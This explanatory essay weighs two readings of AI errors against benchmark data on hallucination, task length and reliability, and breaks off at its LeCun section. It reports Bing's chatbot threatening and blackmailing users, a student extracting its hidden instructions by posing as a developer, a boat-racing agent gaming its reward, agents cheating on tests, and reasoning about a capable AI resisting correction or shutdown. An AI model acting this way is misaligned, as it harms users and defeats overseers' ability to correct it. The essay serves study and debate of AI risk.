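# What AI errors show about AI danger: skeptics' and safety advocates' arguments as error rates fall

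## How the same AI errors came to support two opposite conclusions

Since late 2022, companies have offered the public chatbots, search assistants and coding tools built on large language models, which are programs that generate text. The early products made conspicuous mistakes. They invented court cases, got simple dates wrong and sometimes produced text that insulted or threatened users. Commentators soon treated these mistakes as evidence about whether AI could become dangerous on a large scale, but they drew opposite conclusions. Skeptics argued that a machine that blunders so often is too incapable to be a danger (the argument from weakness). Many people in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing serious harm, argued that companies unable to get rid of the blunders cannot reliably make AI do what they intend (the argument from poor control). People still make both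 arguments, although models now make many kinds of error less often than they did in 2023.

### Mistakes and wrong aims

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word, over and over, across an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real next word slightly more probable. The trained model is very good at producing likely continuations, and these are often true because many people have written down the same facts. But the procedure rewards likelihood and does not check truth. Where the text contains little about a particular fact, it still contains many examples of the form such facts take, such as the layout of a court citation, the usual size of an earnings figure, or the tone of an expert. The model fills in that form with something plausible. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Bing*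 (2023) that language models have "no concept of 'truth'", so they make things up and state them with extreme confidence. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

Developers usually add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's replies, and further training shifts the model toward the kind they preferred. This tends to make a chatbot polite and cooperative.

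Capability is what a model can do at its best or on average, and testers usually report it as the share of test tasks the model completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes its definition of reliability from safety-critical engineering: a reliable system behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes when conditions change, gives warning when it is likely to fail, and fails without serious harm. Suppose two models have the same capability score because each completes 80 tasks out of 100. One fails the same 20 every time, so its users learn not to give it those tasks. The other fails a different 20 on each run, so its users can't plan around its failures. According to the paper, reliability is independent of raw capability, and improving capability does not automatically improve reliability.

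Misalignment is behavior directed at something other than what developers or users intended, rather than a failed attempt at what they intended. A taxi passenger going to the railway station might arrive twenty minutes late and miss the train because the driver misread a sign, or because the driver knew the way and took a longer road to run up the meter. The two rides may look alike from the back seat. A better map would prevent the mistake, but it would only make the deliberate detours harder to notice.

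### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

In early February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its internal codename was Sydney. The errors started in the launch demonstration. As Willison recounts, a fact-checker named Dmitri Brereton found that the chatbot had made up figures in a comparison of company accounts, giving the clothing firm Lululemon earnings of $1.65 a share instead of $2.00. (One other supposed error, about the cord on a vacuum cleaner, turned out to be no error at all.)

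The first outside users then began posting their conversations. One had asked where the new Avatar film was showing. In the reply, reproduced by Fortune (2023), the chatbot correctly gave the date as February 12, 2023, but said the film's release date of December 16, 2022 was still in the future. When the user objected, the chatbot changed the current year to 2022, which was consistent with its earlier error. It also suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and that the user could apologize.

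Other conversations were more menacing. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had posed as an OpenAI developer to get the chatbot to print its confidential instructions, then published them. When he later asked for its opinion of him, the chatbot called him a potential threat and added, "My rules are more important than not harming you." According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, the philosophy professor Seth Lazar received messages threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin him, which then disappeared from the screen. The chatbot repeatedly told Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, that it loved him. Roose had earlier invited it to describe its "shadow self", and Rebecca Watson, in Skepchick's *What's ACTUALLY Scary about Bing's "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), thought the replies needed no deep explanation, because the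 internet is full of science fiction about machines that want their freedom and a text predictor given the right cue will continue the story.

Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes reflected a user's tone back in "a style we didn't intend."

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, saw Microsoft's chatbot as a defective product. In Normal Tech's *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why*, they argued that professing desires and mirroring the user's mood have no use in a search engine, that reinforcement learning could have prevented both, and that Microsoft was irresponsible to release the chatbot as it was. Narayanan considered the defects serious, and told The Washington Post for *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* that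 the chatbot sometimes defamed living people and suggested that users harm others.

Some who saw Bing as a broken product also concluded that it was weak. The Daily Beast's *What Everyone Is Getting Wrong About Microsoft's Chatbot* said Bing "isn't smart enough" to spy on anyone or really threaten them. Mike Solana, in Pirate Wires, compared Roose to a man making scary faces in a mirror.

Holden Karnofsky, who had already been writing about the possibility that AI could overpower humanity, granted much of this. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* he guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story from its training text, that it had probably received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, and that the fix could be straightforward. He did not think Bing itself posed even a remote risk of global catastrophe, but he was disturbed that nobody outside the company could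 say why it behaved as it did. "You just don't know what you just made," he wrote, because developers put in text and money and only then find out whether the chatbot is polite or hostile.

Karnofsky, Narayanan and Kapoor more or less agreed that training could remove the behavior, but they disagreed about what that would prove. To Narayanan and Kapoor, it meant that the behavior's presence was negligence. Karnofsky expected the behavior to fade but thought this might give "false reassurance", since training can change what a model does without revealing what produced the behavior in the first place. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, raised the same worry with TIME, saying that reinforcement learning puts a smiling mask on something alien and an unexpected prompt knocks the mask off.

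How much Bing counts as evidence of poor control depends on how hard anyone had tried to control it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, raised what he called a "scary hypothesis", that such failures are harder to remove from larger and more capable models. In the comments on Hubinger's post, the essayist Gwern Branwen offered a more mundane explanation. Microsoft, racing Google, had taken a powerful new model, trained it quickly on sample dialogues and skipped reinforcement learning. Gwern later added that the model was a version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning, and pointed to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft it needed more training. Gwern's explanation seems better. If so, Bing is good evidence that a company under competitive pressure will release an AI before it finishes training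 it, but rather weak evidence that the full training would have failed. One commenter noted that ChatGPT was better evidence of that, because OpenAI had trained it with human feedback and users were still finding prompts that got around its rules.

It was also unclear whether the threats were misalignment. The researcher John Wentworth, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #1*, thought most were not. In his view, text that reads like a threat does not imply that anything inside the model is planning harm, and he would expect a model to hallucinate such text. He would call output misaligned if it caused harm or if the model had shaped it to cause harm. By this test, the Avatar exchange was a mistake and the threats were closer to fiction than to a plan. Readers can rarely tell from a transcript alone whether a threat was misalignment.

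Leahy called Sydney a "warning shot". Gwern later objected to the term, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" because by definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so someone else can see the same event as a minor bug that somebody will patch.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

People usually make both arguments in passing. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out three other popular arguments against worrying about human extinction from AI as numbered premises, without claiming that any one critic held every premise. The inference from errors can be set out the same way.

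The argument from weakness runs:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to carry out a plan that needs a long run of correct steps.
2. Present models err often.
3. A system that errs often will not get through a long run of correct steps.
4. Therefore present models are not dangerous.

The argument from poor control runs:

1. Developers do not want their models to make these errors, and they try to remove them.
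2. The errors persist.
3. If developers try to remove a behavior and it persists, they cannot reliably make AI do what they intend.
4. The stronger an AI is, the more it matters that its developers cannot do this.
5. Therefore developers lack reliable control over AI, and the lack becomes more dangerous as they build stronger models.

Bing shows a gap in each argument. The argument from weakness covers only harm that an AI causes by carrying out a long plan of its own. It leaves out, for instance, the damage that Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, expected from mediocre AI in very wide use. The argument from poor control holds only if the developers tried to control the system, and Microsoft's developers may hardly have tried. It also applies only to errors that come from a failure to steer the model, and a model that cannot compare two dates may simply lack the skill.

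Swoboda and colleagues summarize the argument behind the premise that control matters more as AI gets stronger. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources. A very capable AI with a goal its developers did not intend would therefore have reason to resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off, and it might succeed where a weak AI with the same goal would fail.

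The two lists don't contradict each other. The argument from weakness concerns how much power AI has now, and the argument from poor control concerns whether its makers can steer it. Someone can accept both, as Karnofsky nearly did about Bing. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about AI than most people, described the systems of February 2023 as "Mostly Harmless" and thought that if Bing had somehow begun hunting down its users, switching it off would have worked. He still hoped the episode would serve as a fire alarm.

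Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reaches a much calmer conclusion from nearly the same two beliefs. It cites hallucination rates and "glitchy" agents (models that carry out many-step tasks using software and other tools) as reasons to think dangerous AI is remote. It then cites other misbehavior as evidence that alignment is unsolved. One agent, trained to collect points in a boat-racing game, learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. The commentary concludes that there is "still plenty of time" to solve the problem. This assumes that developers will learn to steer AI before it becomes powerful, which is the real point of disagreement. The weakness of present models cannot establish that assumption, because it does not show much about how fast AI's power or developers' ability to steer it will grow.

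### What a falling error rate changes

Falling error rates can greatly weaken the premise, in the argument from weakness, that models err often. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, every step must succeed, and the chances are independent. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole plan works about six times in a thousand. At 99.9 percent, it works about nine times in ten. Real plans are messier, since an agent can sometimes notice a slip and try again, but fewer errors per step still make the whole plan more likely to work. The argument therefore needs current error rates. Brookings's description of AI agents as glitchy applied to July 2025, and anyone who wants to rely on it has to check it again for each new generation of models.

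Falling error rates also bear on the argument from poor control, which has as a premise that the errors persist, but it matters a good deal why the errors became rarer. For example, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft announced a cap on Bing chats of five turns per session and 50 per day. Mowshowitz expected this to prevent the strangest conversations, which tended to be long. But the cap itself did not change the model, so anyone who counted alarming screenshots before and after would have recorded an improvement in control that came entirely from restricting users.

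A drop in errors can also mislead when it comes from greater skill. A model that has learned more facts will hallucinate less about them, even if its developers are no better at controlling it. The added skill also makes the model more capable, so any remaining failure of control could do more harm. The same improvement can therefore weaken the argument that AI is too weak to be dangerous and make the argument that developers control it poorly more urgent.

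A skeptic may fairly ask what could count against the argument from poor control if persistent errors show that developers lack control and vanishing errors are false reassurance. It would be evidence of control if developers correctly predicted how a new model would behave before releasing it, or if models stopped doing things they plainly have the skill to avoid, in situations their training did not cover and without a cap on conversation length. A drop in wrong dates and invented earnings figures is not much evidence of control.

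## Which kinds of AI error have become rarer since 2023

A model can make fewer false statements, such as wrong dates or invented earnings figures, and still fail at long tasks or perform the same task inconsistently. Researchers measure these problems separately, and progress has been uneven. The length of task that models can complete has grown several hundredfold since 2023. False statements have become rarer in some models, partly because those models decline to answer more often, but they became more common in others for part of 2025. Consistency from one run to the next has improved little.

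### False statements

Designers of factual tests have to decide how to score correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short factual questions with one right answer each. Graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a good model gets as many questions right and as few wrong as possible. The models in OpenAI's first comparison had no web access, so the results reflected what they had learned in training.

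AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for declining. Total scores range from −100 to 100. A model that answers half the questions correctly and half wrongly gets zero, the same as a model that declines every question. Artificial Analysis also calculates a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly rather than declining.

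Google DeepMind's FACTS tests cover longer answers. In the original version, a model receives a long document and must answer a request using only that document. Other language models judge the replies. They first reject replies that don't properly address the request, so that a model can't score well by saying almost nothing, and then check whether the document supports the remaining replies. A later version adds questions that the model must answer from memory, with a search engine, or from an image, and averages the scores.

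The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of the company's small models, o4-mini (April 2025) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (August 2025), on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two apply AA-Omniscience's formulas to them.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
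| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Correct minus wrong | −51 | −4 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The o4-mini model gave slightly more correct answers, but it answered three questions in four incorrectly and almost never declined to answer when it lacked the correct answer.

Most tests give a point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess can only help. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests will tend to get a model that guesses. If a wrong answer lost the model a point, guessing would raise its expected score only when it was more than 50 percent likely to be right. With a nine-point penalty, the threshold would be 90 percent. OpenAI wants the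 main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers this way, and thinks adding a few hallucination tests would achieve little while hundreds of other tests still reward guessing.

The scoring explains why hallucinations persist, but they start with the training to predict text. According to the accompanying research paper, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), that training would produce errors even if the text contained no mistakes. OpenAI compares a rarely mentioned fact to a pet's birthday, which no program could learn to read from a photograph because there is no pattern to find. Spelling does have patterns, which is why large models seldom misspell words but still invent dissertation titles. (A widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the dissertation of Adam Kalai, who worked on the paper. All three were wrong.)

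OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer. It also argues that small models may be able to identify their limits more easily. For example, a model that has no ability in Māori can say so, while one that has a little must estimate how reliable its answers are.

By this test, gpt-5-thinking-mini showed about as much knowledge as o4-mini and bluffed far less. OpenAI wanted less bluffing and got it without teaching the model more facts, which is better evidence of control than a fall in errors due to greater knowledge would be. The evidence is still modest, because these are two different models, not one model before and after a single change, and the newer one gave more wrong answers than right ones. The fall matters less to the argument from weakness than it appears to, because declining a question doesn't show that a model can answer it.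 But an agent that detects a gap in its knowledge can look the fact up, which is a real gain in capability over a long task.

Progress was also uneven. In OpenAI's first SimpleQA comparison, two early reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) declined to answer more often than ordinary models did. OpenAI suggested that they might be using the extra steps to detect when they lacked an answer. But in April 2025, OpenAI reported that its newer reasoning models hallucinated more often than the older o1 on PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures. The rate was 16 percent for o1, 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and so made both more correct claims and more false ones. o3 did answer more questions correctly than o1.

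All these figures are from 2025 or earlier, and they mostly measure memory. OpenAI notes that some models score close to 100 percent on SimpleQA and so hardly hallucinate on it, but that harder tests and real use include questions that nobody can answer from the information available. A model's rate of false statements therefore applies only to the questions it was asked and the tools it had.

### Failed tasks

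METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Skilled people do each task first, and METR uses the time they take as a measure of its difficulty. A model then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 percent time horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80 percent of the time, so it is always shorter.

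A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works on its own. When a model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who already knew the project would often need much less time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR's staff also look for runs in which a model passed by cheating, and rescore them.

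The 50 percent horizon has grown from seconds to hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and raised the possibility that growth had sped up in 2024.

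By spring 2026 the best models were solving so many of METR's tasks that few were hard enough to measure them. The margin of error on METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 600-fold since GPT-4.

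The 80 percent horizons are much shorter. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The 80 percent horizon then rose to about 4 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

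Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks even 80 percent success is too low a bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objected in 2026 that a graph built on 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance." He wanted results at 95 or 99 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

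Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of about 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours, so making the task four times shorter raised the odds of success from even to four to one. If the odds keep rising at that rate as tasks get shorter, 99 percent reliability, or odds of 99 to one, requires a task about 99 times shorter than 16 hours, which is roughly ten minutes. The same rough calculation gives about seven seconds for Claude Opus 4.5, because its two horizons were much further apart. Both figures are extrapolations, and the gap between them shows how little anyone can infer about near-perfect reliability from results at 50 and 80 percent.

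Marcus's objection may not hold for long, however. METR has found that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, the 99 percent horizon is short but doubling every few months, fast enough to make up a hundredfold gap in a little over two years. Nobody has yet measured whether the 99 percent horizon is growing at that rate.

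METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The November update added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model on work that a program can check, because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder.

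OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of real research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further rates from OpenAI: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. It adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

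In October the agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks more often than they had completed two-to-four-hour tasks in March. By that comparison, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. However, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rate would rise, even without better agents, if researchers stopped delegating tasks they had learned agents couldn't do. Researchers might also delegate harder tasks over time, which would hide some of the improvement.

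Agents' time horizons on real tasks are much shorter than those on METR's chart. OpenAI's agents seem to reach 50 percent success on tasks of about two or three hours, compared with a work week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. The gap is wider at 80 percent success. Naam estimates that agents reach that level on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, yet projections from benchmark scores were about 33 times longer, at nearly nine hours. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

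The argument from weakness can fairly rest on these lower figures, since a plan to cause a catastrophe would resemble messy office work more than a self-contained programming exercise. But these figures are rising too. As of March, agents failed three-quarters of half-day research tasks, but by October that failure rate was out of date, as was any argument that relied on it.

### Inconsistent and unpredictable results

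An average success rate doesn't show how the successes are distributed. An agent that completes a task 80 percent of the time has a 99.8 percent chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, but only a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of succeeding all four times. Researchers call the first probability pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k is more useful to a programmer who can test four versions of some code and keep the one that works, while pass^k is more useful to an airline whose agent issues refunds, because every wrong refund costs money. Even if the agent's success rate rises to 90 percent, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is still only 66 percent.

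Attempts are rarely independent, though. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its pass@4 across all the tasks is about 65 percent and its pass^4 about 35 percent. Treating each attempt as a coin toss would give 94 percent and 6 percent. Estimating an agent's chance of completing a long plan by multiplying the average success rate of its steps has the same problem. Whatever its average success rate, an agent will complete a plan made up of steps it always gets right and will never complete one that includes a step it always gets wrong.

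*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by the Princeton researcher Stephan Rabanser with Kapoor, Narayanan and three others, is the fullest study of these differences. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest, such as GPT-5.5, are older than GPT-6 Astra. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In the other, τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service representative who changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Each agent did each task five times.

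The team divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics. Consistency has four:

- whether repeated runs have the same outcome;
- whether they use the same mix of actions;
- whether the actions come in the same order;
- whether the runs use similar amounts of time and money.

For outcomes, the team averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five.

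The team measured robustness in three ways. In one set of runs, they made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time. In another, they changed formats, for example by renaming fields and writing dates differently. In a third, they reworded each instruction five ways without changing its meaning. Each score compares the agent's accuracy under one of these conditions with its normal accuracy.

To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely confidence matches average success, so a well-calibrated agent that reports 80 percent confidence is right about 80 percent of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. An agent that completes 70 percent of its tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its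 user can't tell which results to check. The third metric, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination.

The last dimension, safety, measures how often an agent breaks a rule, such as the rule against changing a booking without permission, and how serious the breaches are. The team left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a disaster caused by an agent that behaves well 99 times in 100. They defined safety narrowly, as limiting the damage from failures, and did not test whether agents pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

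Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on the more open-ended GAIA. None of the three companies was clearly ahead.

Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft that covered 14 models over 18 months, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put it at 30 to 75 percent. Readers later found a mistake in the draft's calculation of outcome consistency, so those exact figures may be wrong, but in the published version, agents that can solve a task still often fail when they repeat it. They tend to choose similar kinds of action each time but vary the order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

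The other dimensions improved unevenly. Most models already coped well with broken tools and changed formats. They handled reworded instructions less well, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a request slightly differently may run a completely different web search. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, although agents on τ-bench remained badly overconfident. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stalled on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

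Rule-breaking fell markedly. The most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. Most of the remaining breaches were minor, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. The researchers suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and rule-following, but companies publish too little about their training to confirm this. If the researchers are right, the fall is some evidence against the argument from poor control, because developers aimed for a particular behavior and largely got it. But the evidence comes from ordinary customer service, where few agents would have any reason to break the rules.

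The consistency results can also mislead, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score on it. If a better model succeeds on two of the five runs, its score for that task drops almost to zero, although any user would prefer that model. According to the paper, some weak models look consistent on hard tasks because they reliably fail. A flat line on the chart can therefore hide progress, as models move from certain failure through occasional success toward certain success. (The formula also cannot separate random from systematic error, the distinction studied in the "hot mess" experiments.) The flat line still matters to users who need the same result every time, because they gain little from an agent that succeeds only some of the time.

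Two benchmarks, one with 26 usable tasks, are also a narrow basis for conclusions about all agents. The team acknowledges as limitations that it used one software setup for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking.

In their post, Rabanser and colleagues gave three reasons they might be wrong. One was that the choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running any experiments so that their expectations wouldn't influence it. Another was that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since people could perhaps tolerate an agent that fails unpredictably 1 percent of the time. The researchers doubted this for agents that work unsupervised where mistakes have serious consequences. For those agents, they would want between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy before setting reliability aside, and they did not think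 agents built on language models were on course to get there.

Their remaining reason is that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, may still be improving fast in absolute terms. If the trend in reliability continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100 percent in three years. The researchers don't believe it will, because they expect each further "nine" to be about as hard as the last, so that going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes as much work as going from 90 to 99. If each of those steps took two years, an agent that started at 90 percent would reach 99.9 percent after four years and 99.99 percent after six, but would never reach 100.

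They are probably right about the shape of the curve, since a straight line would put reliability above 100 percent a year later. But if each extra nine of reliability (going from 99 to 99.9 percent, for example) takes the same effort, it may not take the same time. The effort going into agents has been growing fast, and if that continues, each nine could take less time than the one before. Even at a steady pace, each nine would cut failures by a factor of ten, which would feel like rapid progress to most users.

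### What has fallen and what has not

| Kind of error | Earlier | Later | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA, small OpenAI models | 75% (April 2025) | 26% (August 2025) | Down by about two-thirds, with no gain in correct answers | OpenAI |
| False claims about public figures, OpenAI reasoning models | 16% (o1) | 33% (o3) and 48% (o4-mini), April 2025 | Doubled or tripled | OpenAI's published test results |
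| Failed software tasks, by 50% time horizon | 4 minutes (March 2023) | About a work week (November 2026) | Horizon about 600 times longer | Lee; Faisal |
| Failed software tasks, by 80% time horizon | 27 minutes (December 2025) | About 4 hours (early 2026) | Horizon about nine times longer | The Decoder; Naam |
| Failed research tasks of 2–4 hours at OpenAI | 77% (March 2026) | 54% (October 2026) | Down by almost a third, perhaps partly through choice of tasks | OpenAI |
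| Failed research tasks of 4–8 hours at OpenAI | 87% (March 2026) | 65% (October 2026) | Down by a quarter, with the same caveat | OpenAI |
| Broken rules in simulated customer service | Models from early 2024 | Models to mid-2026 | Down markedly | *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* |
| Poorly calibrated confidence | Models from early 2024 | Models to mid-2026 | Noticeably better, but still overconfident in customer service | *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* |
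| Failure to tell good results from bad | Models from early 2024 | Models to mid-2026 | Better in customer service, no better on open-ended tasks | *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* |
| Different outcomes on repeated runs | Models from early 2024 | Models to mid-2026 | Little change | *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* |

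## Saba and LeCun: errors as proof that language models cannot carry out dangerous plans

Most versions of the argument from weakness depend on how often models err, so they weaken as errors become rarer. Walid Saba and Yann LeCun, both computer scientists, gave reasons that would still hold as models improved. They traced errors to the basic design of language models and argued that only a new design could eliminate them. Saba concluded that a language model could never carry out a plan to harm people. LeCun argued more generally that a language model's answer becomes exponentially less likely to be correct as it gets longer, which would rule out very long plans, harmful or not.

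### Saba's argument from subgoals

Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, made his case on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, some time after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, addressed an imaginary aunt who has heard experts warn of superintelligent AI and won't be consoled. (Aunt Edna was the philosopher Jerry Fodor's name for an ordinary person with common sense.)

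He called language models a monumental achievement and thought they had refuted many older claims that machine intelligence was impossible. But he thought they would always produce biased text and could never judge whether a statement was true. He attributed these faults to the architecture and training of neural networks, so he expected larger models to have them too.

Saba was concerned only with danger that comes from a machine's own intelligence. A knife can do damage in the wrong hands, and people can come to harm by believing whatever a chatbot tells them, but he did not count either as a dangerous machine. To be dangerous in his sense, an entity must be able to decide on a harmful goal and work toward it. His argument runs:

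1. To cause harm, an entity has to devise a plan.
2. The plan consists of subgoals.
3. Before the entity moves on from a subgoal, it has to know that it has achieved it.
4. To know that, it must know what is true now that was not true before.
5. A language model cannot decide what is true and what is not, so it cannot cause harm.

These steps apply equally to harmless goals. If they were sound, a language model could not fix a bug in a large program, which also takes a plan with subgoals. But agents do fix such bugs, by changing the code, running the program's tests, and revising the code until every test passes. The best models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a week, which they could not do without a way to check whether each part was working.

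The problem with the last step is that Saba uses "knowing" to mean a mental state. He argues that people have beliefs, desires and intentions and can reflect on them, whereas a language model only multiplies and adds numbers. Models may lack beliefs in this sense, but an agent doesn't need them to follow a plan. It only has to detect whether it has reached a subgoal and act accordingly. A thermostat can detect that a room has reached 20 degrees and turn off the heating, whether or not it knows the temperature in Saba's sense.

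An agent can also rely on other programs to detect its errors. Lean, for example, checks formal mathematical proofs line by line. If Lean rejects a step, the model can try another until the whole proof passes. AI systems have written long proofs that Lean accepts. Such a proof would be correct even if the model were as bad at telling true from false as Saba thought.

Saba's argument also assumes that a machine needs desires to be dangerous. But an agent can get a goal from a user or from training. The boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing the race presumably had no desires, yet it pursued a goal its developers had not intended.

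The argument still has some force where an agent can't test its work. An agent trying to deceive an employee with a forged email can't run a program to find out whether the employee believes it. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents judge their own work badly in such open-ended settings, so a plan could well fail because an agent wrongly thought it had finished a stage. However, this is a claim about how often agents misjudge their progress, and it has to be supported with current error rates, like any other version of the argument from weakness. It also covers fewer plans than it may seem to, because many harmful subgoals have clear results, such as whether a stolen password works.

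Plans also don't always need confirmation at each stage. A burglar who has cut a wire may go in without knowing whether the alarm is off. An agent that guessed like this would often fail, but if it could try many times, it might need only a few successes.

### LeCun's compounding errors

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In March 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he presented slides at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory experience to understand anything. He declared in the slides that language models were doomed, and he has shown versions of them ever since.

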